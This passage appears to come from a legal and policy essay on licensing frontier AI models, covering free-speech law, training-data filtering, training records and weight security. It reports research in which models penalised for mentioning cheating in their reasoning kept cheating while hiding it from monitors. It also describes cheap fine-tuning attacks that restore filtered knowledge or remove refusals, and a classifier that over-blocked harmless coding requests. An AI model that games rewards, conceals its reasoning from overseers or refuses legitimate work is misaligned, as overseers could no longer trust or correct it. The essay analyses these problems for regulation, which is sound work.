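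*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) concerned a program for unlocking encrypted DVDs, which the defendant had posted online in both source and object code. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, Connecticut and Vermont, decided whether code is speech by asking whom the programmer was addressing. It said that code addressed to a computer is never speech, code addressed to a program's user sometimes is, and code addressed to another programmer is presumed to be, whether it is source or object code. The court still upheld the federal ban on such programs, because the law targeted the program's capacity to unlock DVDs and not any information in it. *Corley* is therefore better authority on object code than *Bernstein*, and it weakens Mark and Scher's argument.

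The gun cases began with Defense Distributed, a Texas company that publishes files for printing a plastic pistol. In 2016 the Fifth Circuit refused to suspend federal export rules on the files while a lawsuit continued, but it didn't decide whether the files were speech. The Supreme Court declined to review the decision, according to Certpool's *Defense Distributed, et al. v. Department of State, et al*. In 2018 New Jersey made it a crime to give anyone in the state code that can program a 3D printer to make a gun, unless the recipient is a licensed gun manufacturer, according to the Richmond Journal of Law & Technology's *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026).

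The company challenged that law and lost in the Third Circuit on 12 February 2026 (*Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*). The court agreed that code can be speech but held that purely functional code, with no expressive purpose or use, is not speech. Anyone claiming this protection must show that the restricted use communicates ideas. A judge should consider the technical nature of the code, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, what the code is for, and what it conveys, if anything.

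The judges rejected *Junger*'s comparison with music, because playing a score is always expressive, whereas code can make something happen without expressing anything. They preferred the legal scholar Orin Kerr's comparison, that nobody has a constitutional right to rob a bank, even though doing so may be the most instructive way to teach bank robbery.

Defense Distributed lost because its complaint didn't explain what the files contained or how people used them, and it had turned down a chance to add those details. The Third Circuit therefore never decided whether gun files are speech. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) argues that the ruling improves technology companies' chances of protecting their code, if judges find it expressive enough. The ruling binds federal trial courts in Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania. Two weeks after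 it, a federal judge in Florida adopted the Third Circuit's factors and refused to suspend enforcement in another case.

Defense Distributed's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) asks the Supreme Court to choose between the Third Circuit's approach and *Junger*'s. The company argues that a court should consider what code does only after accepting that it is speech. It cites *Green v. Department of Justice* (2022), in which the D.C. Circuit said that writing and communicating code counts as speech. That statement is weaker authority because the government had conceded the point. It could still matter for AI because the FRONTIER Act would send developers' challenges to the federal courts in Washington.

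New Jersey waived its right to respond, but the justices asked for a response, which the state filed on 25 November. As of early December, they had not decided whether to take the case, according to the docket of the U.S. Supreme Court's *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026). They could take it without deciding anything about code, because the petition raises a separate dispute about whether the case belonged in Texas or New Jersey.

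### Algorithms and weights

Mark and Scher expect the First Amendment to protect training and inference algorithms because people write them, discuss them and refine them. Northgate's engineers write Heron's training code in Python, and universities teach many of the same techniques. If an agency required Northgate to get permission before publishing that code, the case would look a lot like *Junger*.

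The law treats running code differently from publishing it. A condition that forbade Northgate to train Heron with a particular reward system would still let its engineers publish the code, teach it and argue about it. When Northgate runs the code in its data centre, it is instructing a computer, and under *Corley* that is never speech. Mark and Scher acknowledge that a company's commercial algorithms raise different concerns from a student's academic project, but they don't distinguish publishing an algorithm from running it. This distinction makes training algorithms considerably easier to regulate than their conclusion suggests.

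Mark and Scher argue that weights instruct a machine, and that people don't discuss trillions of parameters one by one or use them to express ideas to each other. They compare a model to a skyscraper, whose plans have both expressive parts, such as the façade, and functional ones, such as the lift shafts. They admit that critics can reply that a language model's function is to produce expression, so its functional and expressive parts are harder to separate than a building's.

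The fact that people can't read weights isn't enough to exclude them from free-speech protection, because a photograph is speech even though nobody reads the numbers in its file. The better distinction is that somebody chose the picture, whereas Heron's weights, like a camera, can produce things Northgate didn't choose in advance, such as a sonnet, a tax return or an insult.

Tools for producing speech get some protection. In *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on newspapers' ink and paper. That tax singled out the press, whereas a rule for every model that can break into well-defended networks would apply for reasons unrelated to who publishes what.

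The government could also use a comparison that the Third Circuit found helpful. Courts have treated aeronautical charts, which convey information, as technical products like compasses, but they treated an encyclopaedia of mushrooms as speech even though readers who relied on it fell ill. Most people who download weights run them and rely on the result, as a pilot relies on a chart.

Some people download weights to study them, though. If Northgate published Heron's weights with a paper about how the model represents chemical knowledge, other researchers would need the weights to check the findings, just as cryptographers could compile source code like Bernstein's and attack the resulting program. The Third Circuit's factors would favour this release over one aimed at companies that make phone apps. So the same file might be speech in one release and not in another, which is awkward for a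 regulator, especially since a developer can attach a paper to almost any release.

A developer could also argue that weights are protected speech because they are information. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a law restricting the sale of data on doctors' prescriptions, and remarked that creating and disseminating information is speech. The Third Circuit refused to treat the remark as a general rule, because the Court had objected to the law for suppressing marketing messages the state disliked. Other courts may read *Sorrell* more broadly.

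Users also have a right to receive speech. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Court struck down a law that made people ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. If weights are speech, which *Lamont* doesn't establish, researchers who want to download Heron could sue even if Northgate preferred to stay on good terms with the agency.

Mark and Scher are probably right about an ordinary commercial release of weights, but the case law supports them less than they think. A careful agency would write rules on weights that would stand even if a court decided that publishing weights is speech.

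### What a model writes

Heron's answers are in English, so they look much more like speech than the weights do. The difficulty is finding the speaker.

Mark and Scher doubt that courts will treat the model itself as a speaker. Corporations have speech rights because they are associations of people, as the Supreme Court stressed in *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), and no court has extended such rights to an individual non-human. But somebody who uses a model to write a campaign leaflet is speaking through it, even if the wording isn't quite what they had in mind. The argument that the user is speaking gets weaker as the model acts more independently. If a model worked alone for a week and then published 40 leaflets, it would be harder to say what its user had meant to express.

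Law professor Peter Salib takes the opposite position in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, which Mark and Scher cite. He argues that no person communicates anything when a model generates text. The developer doesn't know what the model will write, the user didn't write it, and the model has no rights.

Eugene Volokh, another law professor, bases his argument on the listener's interests. As Mark and Scher report, Volokh observes that the Supreme Court has protected speech by foreign propagandists and by dead people, who have no speech rights of their own, because living Americans benefit from hearing it. That reasoning would cover somebody who asks Heron about gout and wants to read the answer. Mark and Scher object that hearing a tree fall doesn't make the crash speech, so speech still requires some human intention. This is a fair objection to the analogy, since propagandists and dead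 authors meant something by what they wrote.

Still, if Heron's answers had no protection, Congress could forbid chatbots to criticise the president. A court is very unlikely to accept that, so some version of the listener's argument will probably succeed.

Northgate might also claim the answers as its own speech, because it trained Heron to have a particular manner and to treat some subjects in particular ways. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which concerned social media feeds, Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote that an algorithm may carry out its makers' expressive choices. Defense Distributed quotes this in its petition. But Barrett also asked whether the same is true when a company leaves an AI model to determine on its own what counts as hateful. Heron's answers are closer to that second situation.

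Trial courts have begun to consider whether model outputs are speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued the company after her 14-year-old son killed himself following long exchanges with its chatbot. The company argued that the First Amendment barred the claims. The federal judge in Florida let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech, but was not prepared at that early stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech, because the company hadn't explained why words strung together by a language model should count. The parties later settled, and the ruling does not bind other courts.

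In the same month a Georgia state judge ruled for OpenAI in *Walters v. OpenAI*. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had embezzled money from the Second Amendment Foundation. The judge applied ordinary libel law. OpenAI's warnings about errors counted in its favour, and Walters had not shown that the company was at fault. The judge therefore did not need to decide who, if anyone, had been speaking.

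Courts find it easier to apply free-speech law when a person publishes a model's output. In *Kohls v. Bonta* (October 2024), a federal judge in California blocked most of a state law against deceptive election deepfakes. The plaintiff had made a parody video of Kamala Harris, and the judge treated it as his speech even though its voice was AI-generated.

Commands to machines have the weakest claim to protection. If Heron, acting as an agent, instructs a server to delete its files, the message goes from a program to a machine, and under *Corley* the First Amendment doesn't cover such messages. The Third Circuit also pointed out that laws against distributing ransomware don't automatically violate programmers' freedom of expression. An agency therefore has more freedom to restrict Heron's actions than its writing.

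### How hard the government has to work

If a condition does restrict speech, courts next ask whether it is content-based, meaning that it applies because of the speech's subject or message. A rule that applies for some other reason, such as limiting noise or securing a server, is content-neutral.

| Kind of rule | What the government must show |
|---|---|
| Content-neutral | The rule serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing ideas, without burdening much more speech than necessary (intermediate scrutiny) |
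| Content-based | The rule serves a compelling interest, and no less restrictive rule would work as well (strict scrutiny) |
| A permit requirement for speech | Clear standards and access to a court, usually with a short deadline, in addition to the test for the rule itself |
| An order against a particular publication | Publication would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage |

Under intermediate scrutiny, the government must show that the harms are real and that its rule will reduce them in a direct and material way, as the Sixth Circuit noted in *Junger*. But courts often accept the government's predictions about national security. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court assumed that a law forcing the app's Chinese owner to sell it or lose access to the American market restricted speech. The Court applied intermediate scrutiny because the government's concern about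 China collecting users' data was unrelated to what they posted, and it upheld the law. If that concern could justify closing a service with 170 million American users, evidence that a model can break into hospital computer systems should help the government considerably.

Governments usually lose under strict scrutiny, but *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) upheld a ban on giving foreign terrorist groups training and expert advice, even when the advice was about peaceful methods.

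It isn't obvious which First Amendment test would apply to a licence that depends on a model's abilities. *Corley* suggests that a rule about hacking ability is content-neutral, since the danger comes from what the code does to a computer. A rule about chemical weapons knowledge is harder to classify, because examiners have to grade the content of Heron's answers. A limit on how persuasive Heron may be would be harder still to defend, because it would restrict the model for its effect on what people believe, which is close to the core of what the First Amendment protects.

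### Safeguards for a permit scheme

Courts distrust permits for speech even when the underlying rule is acceptable, because an official can use a permit to punish critics quietly and applicants may censor themselves to stay in favour. The rules on permits come largely from cases about film censors and newspaper racks. The Ninth Circuit applied them to software in *Bernstein*.

The agency must have clear standards for refusing a licence. The Commerce Department could refuse Bernstein one whenever an export seemed inconsistent with "U.S. national security and foreign policy interests", which the judges considered little better than no limit. A law that let an agency refuse any model it considered "unsafe" would have the same fault, which legislators could avoid by naming the tests and the score needed to pass.

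*Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), about a state film board, added three procedural requirements. Any restraint before a court rules must be brief, a court must be able to review it quickly, and the censor must go to court and carry the burden of proof. Commerce's encryption rules gave officials 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the president, who had no deadline. The rules also barred judicial review of the final decision. The Ninth Circuit found that the rules failed the first two requirements, so it didn't need to consider the third.

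Judges disagree about how far the *Freedman* requirements extend. In 1990 several justices thought the government needn't start the lawsuit when a rejected applicant is likely to sue. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Court held that a content-neutral permit for events in a park needs adequate standards and access to a court, but not the full *Freedman* procedure. An agency would argue that a model licence resembles the park permit, or even a building permit. Courts don't normally treat a building permit requirement as a restraint on speech just because an official might use it against a newspaper. The Ninth Circuit rejected the comparison between encryption rules and building permits because the encryption rules applied directly to a form of expression.

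Mark and Scher classify limits on open release and API access as administrative prior restraints, which a court would probably allow if the procedure is good enough. That seems right for a well-drafted statute, but the same argument would be a poor defence of the June letter to Anthropic, which gave no reasons and no end date. The FRONTIER Act's delay before ordinary court review would be an obvious ground for challenge. If a scheme gives an official such open-ended discretion over speech, a developer can challenge it without first applying for a licence.

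These safeguards are useful even where a model's weights and answers aren't speech, because Northgate's own opinions still are. An agency can't lawfully refuse Heron a licence because Northgate's chief executive criticised the president. Published tests and a deadline would make it much easier to prove that this was the reason for a refusal.

### Orders against publication

An order not to publish something at all faces a much higher standard than a licensing scheme, which lets most applicants speak once they meet its terms. In the Pentagon Papers case, *New York Times v. United States* (1971), the government tried to stop two newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War, and the Supreme Court refused to allow it. The test in the last row of the table comes from Justice Potter Stewart's opinion. Justice William Brennan's example of sufficient harm was a publication that would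 endanger a troopship already at sea.

In *United States v. The Progressive* (1979), the government won an order from a federal judge in Wisconsin barring a magazine from printing an article on the design of the hydrogen bomb. It dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere, so no appeals court ruled on the order.

Mark and Scher discuss these standards because some people want the government to classify dangerous AI research, as the Atomic Energy Act does for nuclear weapons. They think a court would treat such a scheme as a classic prior restraint and presume it unconstitutional. If Northgate wanted to publish a paper on a more efficient training algorithm, the government might show that publication could not be undone. It would have much more trouble showing that the damage would be immediate if a rival needed months and a large data centre to use the method. Scientists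 can still agree not to publish, since the First Amendment restrains only the government. The physicist Leo Szilard and others withheld nuclear findings from journals in 1940, before any secrecy law required it.

An agency that wanted to keep Heron's weights private would want to avoid this standard. Its best argument would be that it was regulating the transfer of a working machine, and that Northgate could still publish everything its scientists had learned.

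### A download limit and a forbidden subject

Suppose Heron's licence lets Northgate give the weights only to organisations that can protect them from theft. If weights aren't speech, the condition would easily survive a free-speech challenge. If weights are speech, the condition is probably still content-neutral, because it depends on the recipient's security and not on anyone's message. The agency would then have to produce test results showing that a thief could do serious harm with Heron. It would also have to explain why the limit would help if equally capable weights were already free to download.

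Northgate could still publish papers and sell API access, which should help the agency show that the burden is modest. An independent researcher without a secure server would have a stronger objection, which the agency could answer by letting researchers work on the weights at an approved site. Screening recipients is feasible, since Defense Distributed already does it online to comply with New Jersey's law. But if officials had to approve each recipient themselves, the limit would become a separate permit scheme and need the safeguards above. It would be simpler for the agency to publish the security requirements and have Northgate check that recipients meet them.

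Now suppose the licence bars Heron from answering questions about nerve agents. This condition is content-based on its face, so a court would apply strict scrutiny if the answers are speech or if users have a right to read them. Preventing chemical attacks is clearly a compelling interest, but the condition would almost certainly fail because it would also stop Heron from answering a historian's questions about the 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway or a nurse's questions about antidotes.

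A narrower condition, against giving usable instructions for making a nerve agent, has a much better chance of being upheld. The government could cite *Humanitarian Law Project* and *Rice v. Paladin* (1997), in which the Fourth Circuit allowed a lawsuit against the publisher of a manual for contract killers. That publisher had admitted that it intended to help murderers, a concession Northgate would never make. The government's task would be easier if courts adopted Salib's view. But it is hard to see any court upholding a similar condition on abortion or immigration.

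The First Amendment doesn't bind private companies, so Northgate can have Heron refuse any subject. Once its licence depends on blocking certain answers, Northgate has a strong reason to block too much, as Anthropic's new classifier did with harmless coding requests. An agency could limit this by also measuring how often Heron refuses legitimate questions, which would give the agency better evidence in court that the condition was narrow.

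## Requirements on training algorithms

An agency could use four kinds of licence condition to influence how Northgate trains Heron. It could require notice or approval before a large training run, order Northgate to leave dangerous material out of the training data, forbid or require a particular method, or make Northgate keep records that let an inspector reconstruct the run. All four concern work that Northgate finishes before any customer sees Heron, so the agency would depend heavily on what the company showed it.

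### Notice and approval before a run

A notice rule would require Northgate to tell the agency when it planned to start training, where the chips were and roughly how much computation it expected to use. An approval rule would also make it wait for the agency's permission. Belfield thinks a notice rule could become an approval rule as models become riskier, and compares approval to the permission regulators already require for some high-risk biological experiments and rocket launches.

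The comparison is a bit generous, because nobody can test Heron before the training run. Approval would probably be more useful if it were given in stages. Northgate would test the partly trained model at set intervals, and would stop training and report if the model exceeded a given score on, for example, a hacking test.

The agency could check Northgate's declaration against evidence that the company doesn't control, such as chip sales, electricity use and the data centre owner's records. Belfield also describes a proposal for auditors to send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A late answer may mean that the chip is busy with an undeclared run, and the test doesn't reveal what the chip is computing.

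But many of Northgate's chips would be busy anyway, because the company also uses them to serve customers. It could hide a training run in that traffic, spread it over several data centres, or describe one large run as several small ones. Training runs become easier to hide as frontier models need less computation.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the data

A model that has never read about a subject should have trouble explaining it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea on knowledge related to biological weapons, using a two-stage filter. A simple program flagged documents containing words on a list, such as "pathogen", and a small classifier then selected which of those to remove. Filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on filtered documents and one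 on the unfiltered set.

The filtered models did much worse on the weapons-related questions and about as well on general tests. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 300 million tokens (fragments of text) from relevant scientific papers. The filtered models held up well for up to 10,000 steps, whereas safeguards added after training usually fail within a few hundred.

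That is a large improvement, but the attack is still cheap. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) calculates that one such attack takes about ten hours on a high-end chip and costs around $50, if the attacker already has suitable text to train on.

Their own experiments used models that work with proteins instead of text. They removed viral proteins from the training data of models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Filtering hurt performance on viral proteins more in larger models and barely changed performance on other proteins. But about $80 of fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the largest model's lost performance.

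The filter's effect also varied between viral families, which the average didn't show. When the largest model predicted the effects of mutations, the filter mostly worsened its predictions for retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. Its predictions for the influenza family were almost as good as without the filter. An official who looked only at the average for all viruses could have approved a filter that barely reduced the model's ability to predict the effects of flu mutations.

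Data filters work better when they remove individual tokens rather than whole documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered medical content, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, out of the training data for models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. When they removed whole documents, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about a thirtieth of the computation. When they removed individual tokens, it did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than one seven-thousandth of the computation. The filtered models also learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered one did, which answers a common worry that a model must understand a danger to refuse to help with it.

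Filtering doesn't help much if somebody supplies the missing facts. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models did well when a question came with a passage containing the answer. Heron might find such a passage if it could search the web, though the researchers point out that a person with the same search tool could find it without the model.

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot used exclusion on a far larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it planned to publish. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*, the company removed cyber-related data from the training text and the reinforcement learning tasks, while keeping general coding skills. The model scored 81% on a test of finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, against 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. It therefore failed twice as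 often, which could matter in a long attack where every step has to work.

Still, The Next Web gave the previous model's score as 33%. Moonshot could have fully obeyed a law requiring exactly what it did and still released a model far better at hacking than its last one. An article in CTC Sentinel (2026), a West Point journal on terrorism, gives a likely reason from another field: a system that can reason like a doctoral chemist will also understand explosives. Hacking may be especially hard to exclude, because repairing software well requires recognising its flaws.

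To check compliance with a data rule, the agency could examine Northgate's filter, samples of what it kept and removed, and Heron's test results. The agency would then see more than the public does. When O'Brien and colleagues reviewed frontier developers' public statements about filtering in 2025, no developer had given precise details of what it removed, how much, or how well the filtering worked.

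A breach could easily go unnoticed in so much text. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, learned some basic French from English documents that occasionally quoted it. A few overlooked manuals in another language might similarly teach a model some of a forbidden subject. Northgate could also filter its documents carefully and then train Heron on answers from another model trained on unfiltered text. A rule would therefore have to cover synthetic text and practice tasks as well as documents.

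### Banning or requiring a method

The best candidate for a ban is training that penalises a model for what it writes in its reasoning, because developers monitor that reasoning for signs of cheating. Suppose Northgate lowers the reward of its model, Heron, whenever the reasoning mentions a plan to cheat. Heron can avoid the penalty by not cheating or by cheating without mentioning it, and monitoring could miss the second.

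Google found evidence of the second outcome in a small training run that was not part of any production model. A penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, features of the solutions that suggest cheating rose by 26%, while words about cheating fell by 61%. The share of cheating that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the grader, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop.

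An inspector who only read the model's reasoning would have thought it was becoming more honest. To enforce a ban, the agency would have to read the training code and find out what information is used to compute the reward. Google evidently did this by accident, so a sensible rule would require developers to check for the mistake and report it, and would reserve heavy fines for those who did it knowingly or never checked.

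One small run can't show how large the effect would be in Heron, but OpenAI had already reported the same pattern in 2025. *The Most Forbidden Technique*, a post by Zvi Mowshowitz, summarises OpenAI's finding that reasoning models under enough pressure learn to hide their intentions and keep cheating.

A legal ban on training models against their monitors might require little change from careful developers. Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon* quotes Google's statement that it avoids training directly against its monitors or using their output as a training signal. But it would be hard to define what the ban covers. If a monitor flags a bad example and an engineer deletes it from the training set, the monitor has influenced training, though less directly than a penalty would. Northgate could obey a narrow ban while many small decisions like this one gradually taught Heron to hide its plans. A very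 broad ban could stop engineers from fixing problems that the monitor had found.

An agency could also require Northgate to harden the simulated tasks on which its models train and scan them for flaws, as Google does, because a flaw in a task can reward cheating. Northgate would have to keep a list of the flaws it found and show it to the agency. However, a short list might mean either that the tasks were sound or that nobody had searched very hard.

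### Records, and proof that they are true

Most of these checks would require Northgate to keep each version of the training code, the data in the order Heron was trained on it, the reward rules, and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals. An inspector could then load one checkpoint, rerun the next stretch of training from these records, and see whether the result matched the next checkpoint.

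Rerunning everything would take as much computation as the original run, so inspectors would take samples. Suppose the run has 1,000 stretches and Northgate has falsified the records for ten of them. An inspector who reruns 50 at random has about a 40% chance of picking at least one of the ten. Raising that to 97% would take 300 reruns, or 30% of the original computation. Northgate might also need to falsify much less. The 300 million tokens that O'Brien and colleagues used in their attack were under 0.06% of the 550 billion in the original training. They would fit inside a single stretch, and 50 random reruns would have only a 5% chance of including it. Inspectors would do better to combine random samples with a search for sudden jumps in ability between checkpoints.

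Even if the developer is honest, a rerun of training may not match the original exactly, because thousands of chips working together can add numbers in a slightly different order each time, and the rounding errors build up. The inspector therefore has to tolerate small differences, and a dishonest developer could try to keep its deviations within that tolerance.

A successful rerun would show that the recorded data produced the weights, but not where the data came from. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the US science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of training an earlier model, Kimi K3, on the best answers of Anthropic's Fable. Outside tests found Kimi K3 comparatively weak at hacking, which fits the accusation. But that weakness could have many causes, so this sort of inference is a poor basis for revoking a licence.

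Cryptography could in principle provide stronger evidence. Northgate could use a zero-knowledge proof to show that it had carried out a declared calculation, without revealing the data or the weights. Producing such a proof takes far more computation than the calculation itself, so the method suits small models much better than one like Heron.

Another approach is to build monitoring into the hardware. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that monitors all data entering and leaving the chip. These processors could combine their observations into a signed statement, for example that a model took less than a certain amount of computation to train, without revealing the details. They could also check which training techniques a developer used, or block large jobs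 that lack a current licence. If somebody opened the case, the device would erase the secret key it needs to sign statements.

This was still a design in April 2025. Petrie and colleagues were confident that some version was feasible, but expected early versions to compromise on security and on how sophisticated the rules could be. Existing chips could already encrypt their work and verify some things about it, but not yet for jobs spread across many graphics chips, as frontier training is. The harder problem may be specifying the forbidden behaviour for the device. Petrie and colleagues say it would be very difficult to keep training private and also verify that nobody had trained the model to underperform on tests.

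For the next few years, an agency would probably rely on records, partial reruns and interviews with Northgate's engineers. Interviews may be more useful than they seem, because falsifying a frontier training run would take several people, and any of them could report it if the law protected them from dismissal.

### Prescribing a method or a result

An agency can pursue the same aim by telling Northgate how to train Heron or by saying what the finished model must be like.

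| Aim | Rule about the method | Rule about the result |
|---|---|---|
| Limit help with hacking | Remove cyberattack material from the training data | Heron must stay below a set score on a hacking test, even after experts have fine-tuned it |
| Keep Heron's reasoning useful to monitors | Never let the written reasoning affect the reward | A monitor that reads the reasoning must catch a set share of the cheating that testers provoke |

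A method rule is easier to plan for, since Northgate's engineers know before they start whether they are obeying it. But Kimi K3.1 Pro illustrates that obeying such a rule may achieve little. A result rule would have directly tested how well the model could hack. Moonshot seems to have been thinking about results too, since its stated aim in removing the data was to avoid releasing weights that would extend the frontier of cyber capability.

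A result rule also lets developers use better methods. Maiwald and colleagues mention a technique that confines dangerous knowledge to a small part of the network during training, which the developer can remove before release. Northgate could then train once and provide the full version to trusted laboratories and the reduced version to everyone else. A law that required Northgate to exclude dangerous data from training would prevent this.

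Rules that regulate results work badly when nobody can measure the result, which is the best argument for banning training penalties on a model's written reasoning. If Northgate trains Heron not to mention cheating in its reasoning, it damages one of the main ways the agency would measure cheating. Testers can measure hacking by giving the model a network and seeing whether it breaks in. An agency could reasonably ban the penalty outright but let Northgate decide how to keep Heron's hacking score down.

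Any method named in law may go out of date quickly. O'Brien and colleagues published their results on filtering whole documents in August 2025, and by early February 2026 Rathi and Radford had published a far more effective method, filtering tokens. A law drafted between those dates that named document filtering would have required the weaker method.

The rule on written reasoning would have become outdated almost as fast. In September 2026, news reports said that OpenAI's Astra model used "recurrent depth", which lets a model go over a problem repeatedly inside the network without writing anything down. Astra reportedly made only limited use of the technique, but Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety organisation Redwood Research, warned in Ammon News' *OpenAI's new reasoning technique alarms AI safety experts* (2026) that OpenAI could extend it until monitoring the written reasoning became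 useless. A ban written in 2025 on penalising written reasoning would not have covered recurrent depth, because the technique changes where the model does its thinking, not how it is rewarded. Mowshowitz suggested that laws might be needed to prevent a race to the bottom.

In response, OpenAI's Pachocki said that the company would not accept a loss of monitoring ability "beyond a certain level" and would hold back scaling until it regained confidence, as quoted in TechRadar's *Why is there so much worry about OpenAI Astra*. Because the promise is about results, it would cover recurrent depth and whatever comes after it. But a regulator could not enforce it as written without knowing the level and how to measure it. Until somebody works that out, an agency could keep the ban on penalising reasoning but let it expire after perhaps a year, so that officials had to decide whether it still made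 sense.

### Using an algorithm and publishing it

If Congress gave an agency power over training, most of these conditions would probably be allowed under free-speech law, provided they governed how Northgate used its algorithms and not what it published about them. Requirements for notice, approval and confidential records should survive a free-speech challenge, as should bans on particular methods.

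Data exclusion is the most vulnerable of the four because it selects material by subject. The position paper *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) warns that simple filters can remove particular facts or historical events from what a model learns, and that more advanced ones can remove viewpoints. A court would probably see an order to exclude accounts of a massacre as censorship of what users may read, even though it formally regulates only the input to a machine. An order to exclude laboratory instructions for making a virus more contagious would have a much better chance of surviving a challenge. If a court treated that order as a restriction on speech, the agency would still have to show that the order reduced the danger, and Northgate's lawyers would bring up the $50 attack.

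Publishing Heron's training code, or a paper about it, is far better protected. The agency could refuse to license Heron because Northgate had used a forbidden reward, but it should not restrict publication of the method.

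## Requirements on model weights

When Northgate finishes training Heron, it has a file of weights. If Heron has a trillion weights and each takes up two bytes, the file is about two terabytes, small enough for a portable drive. An agency can name that file in a licence, test it, and later check whether a server is running the same one. The know-how behind the file is much harder to identify. RAND points out in a report on protecting algorithmic insights that a company can gather its weights in one place and secure them, while its insights are spread across code, documents, messages and employees' expertise.

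Mistakes with the file are also permanent, because Northgate can't retrieve weights once a thief has copied them or the company has published them. Most conditions on weights therefore have to work before anyone outside the company has a copy. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) accepts that the weights of open-weight models can't be retrieved and proposes releasing these models in tiers.

### Protection against theft

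In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Karpur and colleagues define five security levels by the attackers that each should stop.

| Level | Attacks the system should withstand |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Attempts by amateurs |
| SL2 | Opportunistic attacks by professional hackers |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the most capable state hackers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the same state hackers |

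The report identifies 38 distinct attack methods and estimates which kinds of attacker could carry out each one, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security company Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report. An agency could decide who is likely to want Heron, given what Heron can do, and then use these estimates to set the security level. A modest chatbot might need only SL2, but a model that can break into hardened networks would need a higher level because a foreign intelligence service would have reason to steal it.

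The level that such a model needs is also the hardest to reach. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, whose first version appeared in 2026, describes attackers with state-level infrastructure and expertise years ahead of anything public, and requires only that defences could "plausibly" stop them. *Security*, a talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, mentions that developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' laptops, though the speaker expected them to move the weights into data centres. A licence that required SL5 immediately might keep every frontier model off the market. A more realistic licence would require SL3 at once and a plan with dates for reaching higher levels.

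The agency would also have to turn a level into requirements an inspector can check. The AI Diffusion Rule, an export regulation that the Commerce Department issued in January 2025, contains useful examples. It required certain data centres abroad to keep controlled weights on devices that no other organisation used, vet their staff, and have an accredited outside assessor certify their security every year. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) reproduces the text.

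One of its conditions required an operator to work out the output rate each connection to the weights needed for its proper purpose, and to cap it at that level. If someone could still extract the weights within six months at the capped rate, the connection had to be a narrow, well-secured interface, such as one that only answers prompts.

Sending out Heron's two terabytes over six months requires about 127 kilobytes per second. A user reading a fast answer receives perhaps 400 bytes per second, so about 300 simultaneous conversations would reach the limit. Any popular service exceeds that many times over, which is why the rule didn't simply ban fast connections. But an engineer's maintenance connection doesn't have to send out 127 kilobytes every second for months, and a cap there would make covert theft very slow.

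Inspectors can verify a cap by trying to exceed it. They can also hire skilled hackers to attack the whole system. If the hackers get the file, Northgate has failed, but if they don't, the agency learns only that this team couldn't get it in the time it had, so it should repeat the exercise with different people.

### Limits on publishing the weights

Before approving an open-weight release, an agency should assume that somebody will remove the safeguards. Anyone running a copy can leave out the classifier, and a little fine-tuning usually removes the refusals that Heron learned in training, as O'Brien and colleagues reported. Only one person has to do this, because they can upload the altered copy for everybody else. The agency therefore learns little about an open release from testing Heron's refusals.

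Terms of use do not help much either. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on the sharing site Hugging Face. Only 21.2% came with an acceptable use policy, and 61.4% had permissive open-source licences, which generally do not allow restrictions on use. American courts are also sceptical of terms that users could reach only by following a link. Even where the terms are binding, the original developer usually has no practical way to find out what users are doing with the model. Requiring Northgate to prohibit misuse in its terms would be free for the company but would achieve almost nothing.

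There is a serious case for letting companies publish weights anyway. Microsoft (2026) published an industry letter arguing that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use, that many teams examining an open model will find flaws that outsiders can't detect in a closed one, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. The recall of Fable supports the last argument, since a business running a downloaded model would have kept working on 13 June.

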